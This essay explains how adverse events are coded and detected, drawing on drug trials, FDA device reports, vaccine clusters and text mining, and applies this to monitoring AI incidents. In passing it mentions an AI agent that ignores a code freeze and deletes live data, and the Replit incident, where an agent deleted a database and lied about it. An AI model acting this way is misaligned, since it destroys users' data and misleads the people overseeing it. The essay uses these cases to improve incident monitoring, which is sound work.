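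Schroll and colleagues describe a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, which was initially declared "generally well tolerated" in adolescents. The paroxetine group had an unusually large number of patients with "emotional lability", a term for rapid changes of mood. The FDA and independent experts looked more closely and found that this term had been used only for patients with suicidal tendencies. Other suicidal patients had been coded under "aggression" or "exacerbation of depression". Schroll and colleagues think the miscoding looked deliberate.

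The codes hid the harm in this case, but they also gave the first clue to it. A vague label appeared too often in one group, which led people to read the underlying accounts.

FDA reviewers then looked at other paediatric trials and found mistakes in the opposite direction. In one trial, a patient slapping herself in the face had been counted as a suicide attempt. The agency concluded that analysing such data could raise a false alarm about useful medicines or miss a real danger. It commissioned researchers at Columbia University and the New York State Psychiatric Institute to reclassify the events.

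The researchers created the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA), which has eight categories that separate suicidal events from nonsuicidal ones and from those that can't be determined. An event counts as a suicide attempt only if it involves both self-injury and at least some intention to die. If the patient didn't state that intention, raters may infer it, for instance from a highly lethal act that was clearly not an accident, or from the number of pills and the patient's history. The MedDRA guide discouraged such inferences, but under C-CASA specialists make them by following rules.

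The reports came from 25 trials of nine drugs, with 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17. The review had several stages:

1. The companies searched their trial databases for fragments of words such as "overdos", "hang" and "self-harm" in the labels of events. They found 114 events that were possibly suicidal.
2. The researchers widened the search to all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious events, such as hospital admissions. This brought the total to 427.
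3. The companies wrote a narrative for each event from the trial records and other sources, such as hospital notes.
4. The FDA removed the names of drugs and companies, the patient's main diagnosis and any indication of whether the patient had received the drug or a placebo. The Columbia researchers removed the original labels.
5. Nine outside experts on suicide rated the narratives, with three experts for each event. If they disagreed, they reconsidered the case and then discussed it.

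The wider search could find suicidal events recorded under unrelated labels. It also mixed those events with ordinary accidents, so raters could not assume that every narrative described a suicidal patient.

All three raters agreed independently on 366 of the 427 events, or 86%. Two of the three agreed on another 59, and all three differed on the remaining two. The median intraclass correlation across the categories was 0.89, where 1 would mean that differences between raters accounted for none of the variation. The FDA then asked four of its own reviewers, none of them a suicide specialist, to rate 15% of the narratives, with hard ones overrepresented. They agreed with the experts 89% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.84 out of a possible 1.

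### What the new ratings changed

The experts found 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had labelled as something else. Thirteen involved suicidal thoughts, four were self-injuries with unknown intent, one was a suicide attempt, and one was an act of preparation. In the other seven, the narrative gave reason for suspicion but not enough information to decide.

One of the 26 concerned an 11-year-old who had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself. The original label was "exacerbation of major depressive disorder", which may have been accurate but left out the knife. The researchers found the event only because the boy went to hospital, which made it a serious event and brought it into the wider search.

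The experts also removed 12 events from the companies' original 114. Nine were self-injuries without suicidal intent, two were psychiatric events without suicidality, and one was an accident. Even with these removals, the total rose from 114 to 128.

The companies counted 78 suicide attempts. The experts counted 34, of which 33 were also on the companies' list. The companies had tended to treat any self-injury, and sometimes suicidal thoughts, as an attempt. They had no definition to follow when they were asked to pick out the attempts, which probably explains much of the difference. The original labels had hidden some suicidal events and exaggerated others in the same set of trials.

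The companies and the experts agreed more when the categories were broader. Kappa was only 0.53 for suicide attempts, but 0.69 for all definitely suicidal events and 0.77 for all possibly suicidal events. The studies of MedDRA coders found the same pattern. However, broad categories can't separate a suicide attempt from a passing suicidal thought.

The FDA's estimates of the risk using the new ratings were lower and more precise than the earlier ones based on the companies' labels. It still found more suicidal events among patients on the drugs than among those on placebo. Part of this difference could have arisen because the trials did not ask every patient about suicidal thoughts in the same way. Patients with other side effects may have had more contact with staff, and so more chances to mention suicidal thoughts.

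The narratives had weaknesses too. The companies wrote them, often years after the event, and many contained little about the patient's intent. Even a blind rater who can correct a bad label can't recover details missing from the narrative.

This case depended on fixed categories as well as free text. C-CASA is itself a short, fixed list. It worked better than the old labels because it had clear definitions, specialists applied it to narratives, and the raters didn't know which answer would suit the company. A person reading 427 unclassified narratives could not have compared the drug with the placebo.

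The review also provides little evidence about unknown harms. The FDA already suspected that the drugs caused suicidal behaviour, so the researchers knew to pull overdoses and injuries from the files and could define the categories before anyone began to read. The narratives let them correct the record of a harm that was already suspected. If the drugs had caused a problem that nobody had thought of, the researchers would not have known which narratives to request, and C-CASA would have had no category for it.

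### Duloxetine as a second check

Maund, Tendal and colleagues compared codes and narratives for another antidepressant in *Coding of adverse events of suicidality in clinical study reports of duloxetine* (2014). They obtained the full reports of nine placebo-controlled trials from the European Medicines Agency and searched for suicidal events in the summary tables, the lists of events for individual patients and the narratives. They used patients' identification numbers to match the accounts of each event where they could.

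Completed suicides were easy to identify everywhere, but suicidal thoughts and preparations were not, because they were listed under broader terms in some tables. This was a particular problem with COSTART, the coding dictionary used in six of the nine trials. In an interview titled *Major Depressive Disorder*, Maund explained that the closest available term in those trials was "depression".

Every patient in these trials already had depression, so the code concealed the event almost completely. A table would show a patient with depression who had become depressed. COSTART lacked a term for the event, so even careful coders had to substitute a similar one, whereas MedDRA offered more specific terms. Maund therefore recommends that researchers with access to the original descriptions recode them with the latest version of MedDRA.

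The team also found one event of suicidal thoughts that appeared in a narrative but in none of the tables or lists. They could not establish why, though they suspect the coding conventions. This was only one event across nine trials, but analysing the codes could not have revealed it because it had never been given one.

These results support the C-CASA findings with a different drug, different researchers and a different source of documents. *Duty to Warn*, which defends the FDA's warning about antidepressants and suicidality, describes a third review with similar results. Researchers who examined trial reports for duloxetine, paroxetine, sertraline and venlafaxine found suicide attempts coded as "worsening depression" and "emotional lability", although the narratives described them clearly. The article also doubts that the FDA's re-rating dealt with all the mislabelled events.

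COSTART had no specific code for suicidal thoughts, just as a fixed list may have none for a new failure mode. But psychiatrists had known about suicidal thoughts long before anyone compiled COSTART, so Maund and colleagues could search for the missing events by name. COVID-19 is a better model of a new problem because it was new to doctors and had no code in MedDRA when it appeared.

### Deaths filed as something else

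Device reports to the FDA have a field much simpler than a dictionary of 78,000 terms, in which the reporter marks the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. Reporters are supposed to choose "death" if the device may have contributed to the patient's death or if the cause of death is unknown.

Lalani and colleagues (*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration*, 2021) used a program to search almost three decades of MAUDE narratives for words that suggest a serious injury or death, and found 290,141 reports. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the others, and the patient had died in 23% of them.

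Applied to all the other reports, this proportion implies about 31,552 more deaths. That brings the total from 151,145 to roughly 182,700, so about 17% of the deaths were in the wrong category or in none. This figure is easy to confuse with 23%, the share of reports not filed as deaths in which the patient had died. ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds*, for instance, gives 23% as the share of reports about patients who died that were miscategorized.

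An earlier study of two heart devices found similar proportions. According to MassDevice, 97 of 392 deaths (about 25%) linked to the MitraClip, which repairs a leaking heart valve, were categorized as injuries or malfunctions. For the Sapien 3, an artificial valve, the figure was 217 of 1,238 (17.5%).

Some of these classifications may have been correct. The FDA says that the word "death" in the text is not enough for a report to count as a death; the reporter must believe that the device was, or may have been, a factor. Many people who receive implants are already very ill, and a patient can die of heart failure a week after an unrelated fault in a monitor. The 17% therefore measures how often narratives mention a death that the category doesn't show, and the share of actual misfilings could be lower. But a manufacturer that doesn't know why a patient died is supposed to choose "death",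 so doubt about the cause doesn't justify choosing "malfunction".

The consequences depend on how the FDA treats each category, which is disputed. Lalani and colleagues write that deaths are the only category in which the agency routinely reviews every report. The FDA says it reviews every report it receives, and a spokesperson told MassDevice that its analysts rely on the narratives as well as the reporter's category. Madris Kinard, a former FDA official and a co-author of both studies, said analysts read deaths first, then injuries, then malfunctions, and may not reach everything at the end of the queue. Kinard's company sells software for searching these reports, so she has an interest in the problem, but the volume of reports makes her account plausible. She told MedTech Dive that by 2021 about 150,000 were arriving each month, more than twice as many as in 2014.

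The categories also differ in size. BMJ Group reports that manufacturers sent the FDA 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and the end of 2022, including 13,587 reports of deaths and almost 2.9 million of malfunctions. A report filed as a death is one of a few thousand a year, while the same report filed as a malfunction falls into a category roughly 200 times larger, where anyone who does read it is unlikely to give it the same attention.

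A manufacturer could exploit this. Manufacturers submitted over 95% of the reports, which Lalani and colleagues regard as a possible conflict of interest. Their data can't show motive, however, because a busy employee who honestly blames the underlying disease would leave the same record as one who wants to avoid an investigation. According to Kinard, the FDA can't correct the category itself and has to ask the manufacturer to resubmit the report.

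These deaths were comparatively easy to find because reporters use a small stock of words for a death, such as "expired", "passed away" and "autopsy", which a program can search for. No such list exists for unfamiliar device failures. The misfiled reports may still contain some of these failures, since a death that first looks like a minor malfunction could be the first sign of an unknown fault. But Lalani and colleagues set out to count deaths rather than look for new causes.

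Some evidence suggests that manufacturers can change how they file. In 2016 Kinard examined reports on a nerve stimulator made by Cyberonics and found a similar problem. After CNBC covered her findings, the company, by her account, began to tick the "death" box on reports where it applied. She had not seen any other manufacturer do the same.

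## Why a new failure mode can stay invisible in coded counts

When a regulator receives too many reports to read one by one, its analysts use counts of the codes to decide where to look first. Reports of a new failure still get coded, but even a serious problem often doesn't raise any existing count enough to notice.

### Comparing shares of reports

Disproportionality analysis starts from four numbers for each pair of product and code:

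| | Reports with the code | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| The product | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the code's share of the product's reports, divided by its share of the reports on everything else:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

If 4% of the reports on one drug mention a rash, compared with 1% of the reports on all other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the comparison works because the other reports cover a wide mix of products, most of which have nothing to do with the event. They therefore show roughly how often the event is reported anyway.

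A high ratio can be a fluke when there are few reports, so analysts add conditions. *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system events*, which examined an HIV medicine, required a PRR above 2 and a chi-squared value above 4 for an alarm. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. Analysts often require at least three reports as well, which *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase based on the FAERS* explains is to avoid alarms based on isolated anecdotes.

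Two other measures are common. The reporting odds ratio divides a/b by c/d, and is almost the same as the PRR when the code is rare. It usually raises an alarm if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 1. The information component compares a with the number of reports expected if the product and the code were unrelated, and expresses the result as a base-2 logarithm. A value of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. It is a Bayesian measure that starts by assuming no association, so a handful of reports moves it only a little. It raises an alarm if the lower end of its interval is above 0.

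PROTECT, a five-year European research project on drug safety methods, tested many of these measures and found them equally effective, according to the European Medicines Agency's *PROTECT* (2016). The threshold for an alarm had more influence. If it is too low, analysts waste time on false alarms, and if it is too high, they find real problems late or not at all.

These measures all describe reports, not patients, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that a drug quadruples anyone's risk. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) warn in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* that people often misunderstand what the method is for and draw wrong conclusions from it.

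### Twelve reports, coded three ways

Imagine a database of 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern one AI coding product. Twelve of those 1,000 describe the same new failure, in which an agent ignores a freeze and deletes live data. The PRR depends almost entirely on what the coders do with the twelve:

| Where the 12 reports go | Share of the product's reports with the code | Share of the other 99,000 | PRR |
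|---|---|---|---|
| A code of their own, which appears twice elsewhere | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 2 (0.002%) | 594 |
| Two under each of six existing codes | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) for each code | 990 (1%) for each code | 1.2 for each code |
| All under "other" | 62 of 1,000 (6.2%) | 4,950 (5%) | 1.24 |

The second row assumes that coders disagree about where an unfamiliar failure belongs, and that each of the six codes normally applies to 1% of reports. The product would have had about ten reports under each code anyway, so two more make little difference. In the third row, the product already had about 50 reports under "other", so the twelve are again a small addition.

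Only the first row is flagged. In the other two, the PRRs are well below 2, and the chi-squared values, about 0.4 and 3, are also too low.

Without its own code, the failure can still raise an alarm, but only after it becomes much more common. Three reports would be enough if it had its own code. It would take about 50 reports to bring the PRR up to 2 if the coders put them under "other", and about 60 if they spread them over the six codes.

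A more permissive rule would shorten the wait. For the twelve reports under "other", the lower limit of the reporting odds ratio is 0.97, and with fourteen reports it would just pass 1. The European Medicines Agency advises against requiring a lower limit higher than 1, because analysts might then miss reactions whose risk a drug raises only modestly. But a permissive rule also produces more false alarms. From this alarm, an analyst would learn only that the product has slightly more "other" reports than usual, and would still have to read all 62 and notice that twelve of them describe the same kind of incident.

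Very broad codes also limit the PRR, which can't exceed 1 divided by the code's share of the other reports. MIT code 7.3, for example, covers about a quarter of the coded incidents in the AI Incident Database. Even if every incident involving a product had that code, the PRR would be only about 4. For the PRR to reach 2, more than half of the product's incidents would need the code.

Even the PRR of 594 could not have been anyone's first warning, because the code would exist only once someone had noticed the failure.

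Drug regulators have this problem less often than one might expect, because they are usually looking for a new link between a medicine and a type of harm that already has a code. When a new medicine turns out to cause liver damage, for example, MedDRA already has codes for liver damage. Disproportionality analysis is good at finding new pairings of a known product and a known code, described earlier as known failures in new settings. An AI taxonomy with two dozen categories has far fewer codes available for such pairings.

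One check that doesn't depend on codes is to watch the total number of reports about each product. If the coding product normally received ten reports a month, a dozen extra in one month would stand out, whatever their codes, but a dozen extra spread over three years would not. The European Medicines Agency suggests this check for problems that come on suddenly, such as a manufacturing fault or a new form of misuse. It cautions that totals also rise when a product gains users or gets bad publicity, and that researchers have done little to test how well the check works.

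### Finer or coarser codes

In the example above, combining the six codes over which the reports are scattered would not make the failure any more visible. Together, the codes would cover 7.2% of the product's reports and 6% of all others, so the PRR would still be 1.2.

The result is different when the codes are rare. Suppose the coders had spread the twelve reports evenly over six codes that each appear only twice in the rest of the database. Each code would have a PRR of 99 but would fail the three-report minimum, with only two reports. Combining the codes would keep the PRR at 99 and raise the number of reports to twelve, well above the minimum. Combining codes therefore helps when a long list has left very few of a failure's reports under each code, but not when those reports share their codes with many unrelated ones.

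MedDRA has enough terms for the first problem to be realistic. In March 2021 it had 24,820 preferred terms, grouped under 1,737 high level terms and 337 high level group terms, according to *Propensity-Score-Matched Evaluation of Adverse Events Affecting Recovery after COVID-19 Vaccination*. Its researchers switched from preferred terms to high level terms because they thought the finer ones were too fragmented to show differences between vaccines. *A case report*, on another way of grouping side effects, discusses the underlying conflict between coders, who need many precise terms to describe a case well, and statisticians, who need related terms to be linked so that they aren't working with tiny counts.

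Studies have reached different conclusions about whether grouping helps in practice, partly because they measured different things. Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, searched five years of FDA reports on 26 drugs with three statistical methods. They measured the share of alarms that concerned reactions missing from the drug's original label but with some support in published research. With all three methods, the share was lowest for preferred terms, higher for high level terms and highest for standardised MedDRA queries, which are ready-made sets of terms about one medical condition.

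This favours grouping, but the study measured the quality of the alarms, not how early they came. Pearson and colleagues also note that an alarm for a group is less specific, so someone has to check the individual terms to find which one caused it.

The European Medicines Agency favors preferred terms. Citing work by Hill and colleagues from the PROTECT project, it says they are a good choice for both finding real reactions and avoiding false alarms, and that no formal MedDRA grouping has proved better. It makes an exception for terms that are synonyms in practice, meaning that someone reporting a single patient, without a specialist's assessment, could reasonably be unsure which of two terms to use. The same test could work for an AI incident database. If an ordinary reporter could not tell "ignored an instruction" from "exceeded its authority", analysts should probably count the two together.

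Another team, which built tools for searching MedDRA, had a similar result. Grouping terms produced more signals but not necessarily earlier ones, according to *How to interact with medical terminologies?*. The researchers suspected that their groups were too large.

A newer approach avoids fixed groups altogether. Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, most of whom work for the drug company GSK, let each preferred term borrow evidence from terms with similar meanings. The method has four steps:

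1. It calculates the information component for every term reported with a drug.
2. It scores how close each term is in meaning to the term of interest, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (synonymous), using the structure of two medical dictionaries.
3. It averages the results for the related terms, giving more weight to those that are closer in meaning and to those with more precise estimates.
4. It uses that average as a starting assumption, mixed with a neutral one in case the related terms mislead, and updates it with the reports on the term itself.

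The researchers tested this on FDA reports from 2015 to 2019 about 69 recently approved drugs. They checked which of the reactions that were later added to the drugs' labels had raised an alarm before the label changed:

| Method | Later label additions that raised an early alarm | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each preferred term on its own | 50.1% | 16.1% |
| Borrowing equally within a high level group term | 55.7% | 13.9% |
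| Borrowing by similarity | 57.0% | 14.5% |
| Borrowing by similarity, with a stricter threshold | 51.4% | 16.4% |

At the standard threshold, borrowing by similarity also raised alarms more than five months earlier on average than treating each term alone. But much of the gain in reactions found came from accepting more false alarms. At the stricter threshold, where the false alarm rates were nearly equal, the method found only about one percentage point more of the reactions.

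The choice of group can weaken or strengthen a signal. In the 2025 version of the paper, Haguinet and colleagues describe a drug with reports of meningitis. MedDRA's high level group for that term also contains pneumonia and the common cold, and including those weakened the signal. Including bacterial and aseptic meningitis, which are much closer in meaning, strengthened it. For another drug, borrowing by similarity raised an alarm about mouth ulcers roughly two and a half years before the simple method did. MedDRA's hierarchy also places some similar terms far apart, such as "eyelid oedema" and "periorbital oedema", which both describe swelling around the eye.

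We can learn little from these tests about failures that have no code. Haguinet and colleagues took their list of correct answers from drug labels and matched each one to a preferred term, so every reaction they looked for had a code. A similar search for COVID-19 in early 2020 would have had no term to start from.

### Looking at codes in combination

Each calculation so far has covered one code or group of codes at a time. But a report can have several codes, and a combination can be unusual even if each code is common.

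Coders might have given each of the twelve reports the same three codes, for lost data, an ignored instruction and a false statement. If each code normally applies to 5% of reports, each would have a PRR of only 1.24, the same as "other". But if the three codes were independent, all three would normally appear together in only about one report in 8,000, and the combination would be nearly 100 times as common among the product's reports. Real codes tend to occur together, since an agent that ignores instructions is also more likely to lose data, so the true ratio would be lower, but it could still be far above 2.

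An analyst can calculate this only after choosing which three codes to combine, and a list of a few hundred codes has millions of possible triples. Cluster analysis avoids that choice by grouping reports with similar sets of codes, and people then interpret the groups.

*Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (Chandler et al., 2017) applied it to reports about human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines. By then, reports had led to separate signals for complex regional pain syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome, and postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up. The conditions have overlapping symptoms, but earlier reviews had mostly considered them one at a time.

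The researchers took every HPV vaccine report in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, up to the start of 2015. Their program found 54 clusters of at least five reports. The four largest contained 71% of the reports and described side effects already listed in the product information. Clinicians then reviewed the remaining clusters and picked out four, with 694 cases in total, that seemed relevant to the three signals.

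The most common codes in these four clusters were headache and dizziness, with either fatigue or fainting. None of these would attract much attention alone, but the share of serious cases ranged from 44% to 89% across the clusters, compared with 24% of HPV vaccine reports overall. Only a minority of the cases had a code for a diagnosis that would explain the symptoms, so someone searching for "postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome" would have missed most of these cases.

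Chandler and colleagues then calculated PRRs for the combination itself. Among females aged 9 to 25, headache and dizziness with fatigue or fainting was more common in reports on HPV vaccines than in reports on other vaccines and medicines. This held when they left out reports from Japan and Denmark, where two of the signals had come from.

This is the best argument for codes in this section. The coders had no diagnosis to record, but they had recorded each symptom, so the pattern was still visible in the combination of codes. That depended on a list of specific codes and on coders who used several of them per report. AI incident records may have too few codes for this. The agent incidents in Kumar and colleagues' catalogue have about two OWASP codes each, and the Replit record in the AI Incident Database has a single MIT code for the type of risk.

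However, doctors already suspected the three syndromes, so the clinicians knew which four of the 54 clusters to examine closely. Without that suspicion, they might have overlooked a group of teenagers with headaches.

### How stable the groups are

The method later became vigiGroup, which Norén, Meldau and Chandler (2021) describe in *Consensus clustering for case series identification and adverse event profiles in pharmacovigilance*. It assumes that reports come from hidden groups, each with its own typical mix of codes, and estimates which group each report belongs to. A single run can give unstable results, so vigiGroup repeats the analysis and keeps two reports together only if they repeatedly end up in the same group. It also makes estimates based on few reports less extreme.

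The researchers tested vigiGroup on three randomly chosen drugs, sumatriptan for migraine, ambroxol for coughs and tacrolimus for transplant patients. To check stability, they used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings of the same reports agree. vigiGroup scored between 0.80 and 0.92, where 1 means the groupings are identical. To check that the groups made medical sense, they tested whether assessors could spot a report that did not belong with the others. The assessors succeeded 86% to 94% of the time.

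Neither test shows that vigiGroup finds real harms, or finds them sooner. A group can be stable and medically coherent and still consist of well-known side effects. There is some evidence from practice. Staff at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which developed the program, report in the Drug Safety Matters podcast *Improving signal detection with vigiGroup* that it picked out a number of potential signals for COVID-19 vaccines.

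### When publicity makes a cluster

The HPV case also shows that a cluster of reports is far from proof of a causal link. In November 2015 the European Medicines Agency concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link between the vaccines and any of the three syndromes, as Ward, Thorsen and colleagues (2019) recount in *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports after human papillomavirus (HPV)*. The agency noted that most of the POTS reports came from a single Danish clinic. A nationwide Norwegian study also found no association between vaccination and chronic fatigue syndrome. Chandler and colleagues themselves called the causal question uncertain.

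Ward and colleagues ran their own cluster analysis on 963 serious Danish reports submitted between September 2009 and July 2017. They deliberately included the years after 2014, which Chandler and colleagues had left out to limit the influence of the news media. In March 2015 a Danish documentary, *The vaccinated girls*, caused widespread alarm, and vaccination rates fell sharply.

The analysis found four clusters, and fatigue, dizziness and headache were the most common codes in all of them. In one cluster of 130 reports, most also mentioned cognitive problems, abdominal pain, painful urination and disturbed sleep. People submitted 95% of those reports after the start of 2015, including 45 in a single week in December 2015, so the pattern may reflect a surge in reporting rather than a new syndrome.

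The researchers think media attention probably produced this cluster, and they suggest that a change in medical definitions also contributed. In 2015 an influential US body revised the criteria for chronic fatigue syndrome to emphasise cognitive and sleep problems, so doctors and patients may have begun to mention symptoms they had previously left out. On either explanation, the cluster reflects a real change in what people reported, but not necessarily in what happened to them.

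The symptoms are also common without any vaccine. In a large survey of Danish schoolchildren, 30% of 13-year-old girls had headaches every week and 20% felt dizzy. Hundreds of thousands of girls were vaccinated, so many would have developed these symptoms soon afterwards by coincidence.

One of the main differences between the Danish clusters was the number of codes per report, with a median of 42 in one cluster and 5 in another. So the program was partly sorting reports by how thoroughly someone had filled them in. An AI database could easily have the same problem. A well-publicised incident like the Replit deletion would get many more codes than a two-line complaint, so a program might separate the two even if the failure was identical.

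AI reporting is at least as exposed to publicity as vaccine reporting. After a news story about an agent that deleted a database and lied about it, users who would have reported only a deletion might start reporting the lie too. An analyst could check for this as Ward and colleagues did, by comparing the dates of the reports and the news coverage. But a sudden rise would not prove publicity was the cause, because a faulty software update could also produce one.

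The Danish study's 963 reports contained 1,144 different codes, three quarters of which appeared in five reports or fewer. The model could not reliably estimate probabilities for so many codes from so few reports, so the final analysis used only the 192 most common. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed small clusters with rare codes, where a new problem would probably first appear. They also had no access to the narratives, so they could not check whether the reports in a cluster described the same experience.

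## How narratives are searched for failures nobody has named

Analysts can also use software to scan the text of the narratives and pick which ones to read. A keyword search or a trained classifier finds narratives that match what the analyst has decided to look for. A grouping method puts similar narratives together, and the analyst reads some from each group to work out what they have in common. Grouping can therefore point to a failure that nobody has named, whereas a search can turn one up only if someone reading the results happens to notice it.

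| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Narratives and a list of words | Narratives that contain the words | Misses reports that use other words |
| Supervised classification | Narratives that people have labelled, then new ones | A label for each new narrative | Misses cases unlike the labelled examples |
| Topic model | Narratives and a number of topics | Lists of words that tend to occur together | Finds subjects rather than failures |
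| Grouping by text embeddings | Narratives converted into numbers | Groups of narratives with similar meanings | Groups different failures that share a setting |
| Summarising before grouping | A language model's summary of each report | Groups of similar summaries | Puts a report in the wrong group because the summary is wrong |

### Keyword search

The reviews of antidepressant trials and of deaths in MAUDE both began with keyword searches, which suited them because the researchers could list most of the relevant words in advance.

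Even a search for one well-understood problem misses cases. *Implementation and comparison of two text mining methods* covers 2,533 drug safety narratives, of which 42 described a particular kind of medication error. The two text mining methods found 38 and 33 of them, and a standard method found 37. Recall, the share of true cases a method finds, therefore ranged from 79% to 90%. The weakest method missed two cases because its search rule included too few vocabulary variations, and two more because the narratives never clearly stated which product was involved, although a reader could have worked it out.

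A longer word list does not necessarily solve this. Polepalli Ramesh, Belknap and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Recognizing Medication and Adverse Event Information*, tested programs that mark the drugs and side effects mentioned in 122 narratives from the FDA's drug reports. They scored the programs by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a program's finds that are correct:

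F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that looked up words in a large medical vocabulary scored between 0.41 and 0.46. A program trained on annotated narratives, which also used grammar and the surrounding words, scored 0.73 on the passages that two annotators had marked the same way. The best score fell to 0.66 when the test also included passages where the annotators had disagreed and a physician had made the decision.

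Because the trained program uses context, it could in principle mark a side effect that isn't in any dictionary. Someone would still have to compare the marked phrases with the existing codes to notice that a code was missing.

### Classifiers trained on examples

To build a supervised classifier, people label a set of narratives, and a program learns which features distinguish one label from another. It then labels narratives that nobody has read.

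In *Text mining for the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, Botsis, Nguyen and colleagues used 6,034 US reports about the H1N1 flu vaccine. Medical officers had marked 237 of them as possible cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. A rule-based classifier found 79% of the possible cases and correctly left out 94.8% of the other reports. At those rates, it would flag about 187 possible cases and 301 other reports, so only 38% of the flagged reports would be correct. It would still be useful because officers would have to read fewer than 500 reports instead of 6,034, though they would not see the 50 or so possible cases it missed.

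Rare events are harder. Wang, Lyell and colleagues, in *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, had 275 known reports about such devices among almost 5.4 million in MAUDE, or one in roughly 20,000. They trained four classifiers on three quarters of the data, tested them on the rest, and then ran them on 895,627 later reports:

| What the classifier used | Precision in the test | Recall in the test | Later reports flagged | Confirmed by reading |
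|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative only | 94% | 72% | 43 | 31 |
| Narrative and type of device | 97% | 76% | 38 | 38 |
| Narrative and brand name | 93% | 75% | 38 | 38 |
| All three | 100% | 94% | 7,707 | Not given |

The recall figures may be too high. The researchers list 27 reports that the narrative-only classifier missed, and the test set contained 68 relevant reports, which would make the classifier's recall about 60%.

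The classifier that used all the inputs did best in the test but failed on the later reports, flagging thousands. Wang and colleagues suspect that it fitted its few examples too closely. Of the other three, only the narrative-only classifier found devices outside the known set, and it also made all the confirmed mistakes. Five of its 12 false alarms concerned ordinary devices with problems such as poor image data, which people describe in much the same words as problems with the devices it was meant to find.

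A classifier can therefore find a known kind of problem in an unfamiliar product. All three working classifiers flagged the same 29 reports, but 26 of those involved poor data from imaging systems, the main problem in the training examples. Two of the others were more serious because a consumer heart monitor had apparently misread a dangerous rhythm or missed an abnormal one.

Classifiers built on newer language models still depend on examples. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* describes a classifier for health software problems in MAUDE, built on a model trained on clinical text and tuned with 2,964 labelled reports. An analysis found that words such as "handheld", "computer" and "software" strongly influenced its decisions. A nurse might describe the same kind of problem without using any of these words, for example by writing only that the screen showed another patient's results.

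### Topic models

A topic model needs no labelled examples. It treats each narrative as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. The chance that a given word appears in a narrative is then:

P(word in narrative) = sum over all topics of [the topic's share of the narrative × P(word in topic)]

The program uses only the words, and estimates the topics and their shares based on which words occur together. An analyst has to choose the number of topics beforehand and name them afterwards.

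Much of the research on this method uses NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. It was set up after an airliner crew misunderstood a clearance and hit a Virginia mountain in 1974. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain, but only that airline's pilots had received a warning.

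Kuhn (2017), in *Topics and Trends in Incident Reports*, applied a topic model to ASRS narratives from January 2010 to April 2015. He tried between 6 and 100 topics, found no clearly correct number, and settled on 17. One topic had words such as "fuel", "tank", "gear" and "pump", so he labelled it "fuel pump, tank, landing gear". The label covers several quite different mechanical problems, so a reader would have to return to the narratives to find out what had failed.

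Kuhn then looked only at San Francisco's airport, where common phrases and topics pointed to two approach paths, the Quiet Bridge Visual and the Tip Toe Visual. He acknowledges that many local traffic managers would already have known about them, but an outsider could learn about them this way without interviewing anyone. He concludes that the method finds known issues with little expert help and can uncover some unreported ones, but without enough detail to act on.

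The groups can also be wrong. Paradis, Kazman and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Topic Finding in the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, used 30 sets of 50 reports that ASRS analysts had compiled by theme. They mixed each of the 435 possible pairs of sets and checked whether a topic model could separate them. The adjusted Rand index was 1.00 for cabin smoke and controller reports, a perfect separation. For drones and bad weather it was -0.01, no better than random. Maintenance reports were the easiest to separate, probably because mechanics use distinctive words. The model was even given the correct number of themes, which nobody would know for a month of new reports.

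*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) points out that a topic also does not capture how the events in a report are connected. A topic with the words "agent", "database", "delete" and "freeze" would fit the Replit incident, but it would also fit an incident in which an agent obeyed the freeze after an engineer deleted the database.

### Grouping by meaning

Text embeddings make searches less dependent on exact words. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It usually compares two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

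Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used embeddings in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* to link new reports to existing incidents in AIID, a job that editors do by hand. Their data had 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. For example, two news stories about a robot puncturing a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse belonged to one incident. The system compares a report's title and text with every incident and ranks the incidents by similarity. The correct incident was among the top three for 98.2% of reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard method based on shared words. When the embedding system used only the title, the figure was 77.2%.

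Russo and colleagues did not test whether a report with no good match can be treated as new. Every report in their data had a correct incident to find, and they measured where that incident ranked, not whether its score was high enough to be convincing. The system always ranks some incident first, even if none is right. A fair test would remove every report on some of the incidents and check whether the remaining matches scored noticeably lower.

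A low score could also flag a known failure as new simply because the event was new. The opposite mistake, treating a new failure as a known one, is more worrying. A report about a warehouse robot with an unfamiliar fault could score highly against the bear repellent incident because both would mention a robot, a warehouse and injured workers.

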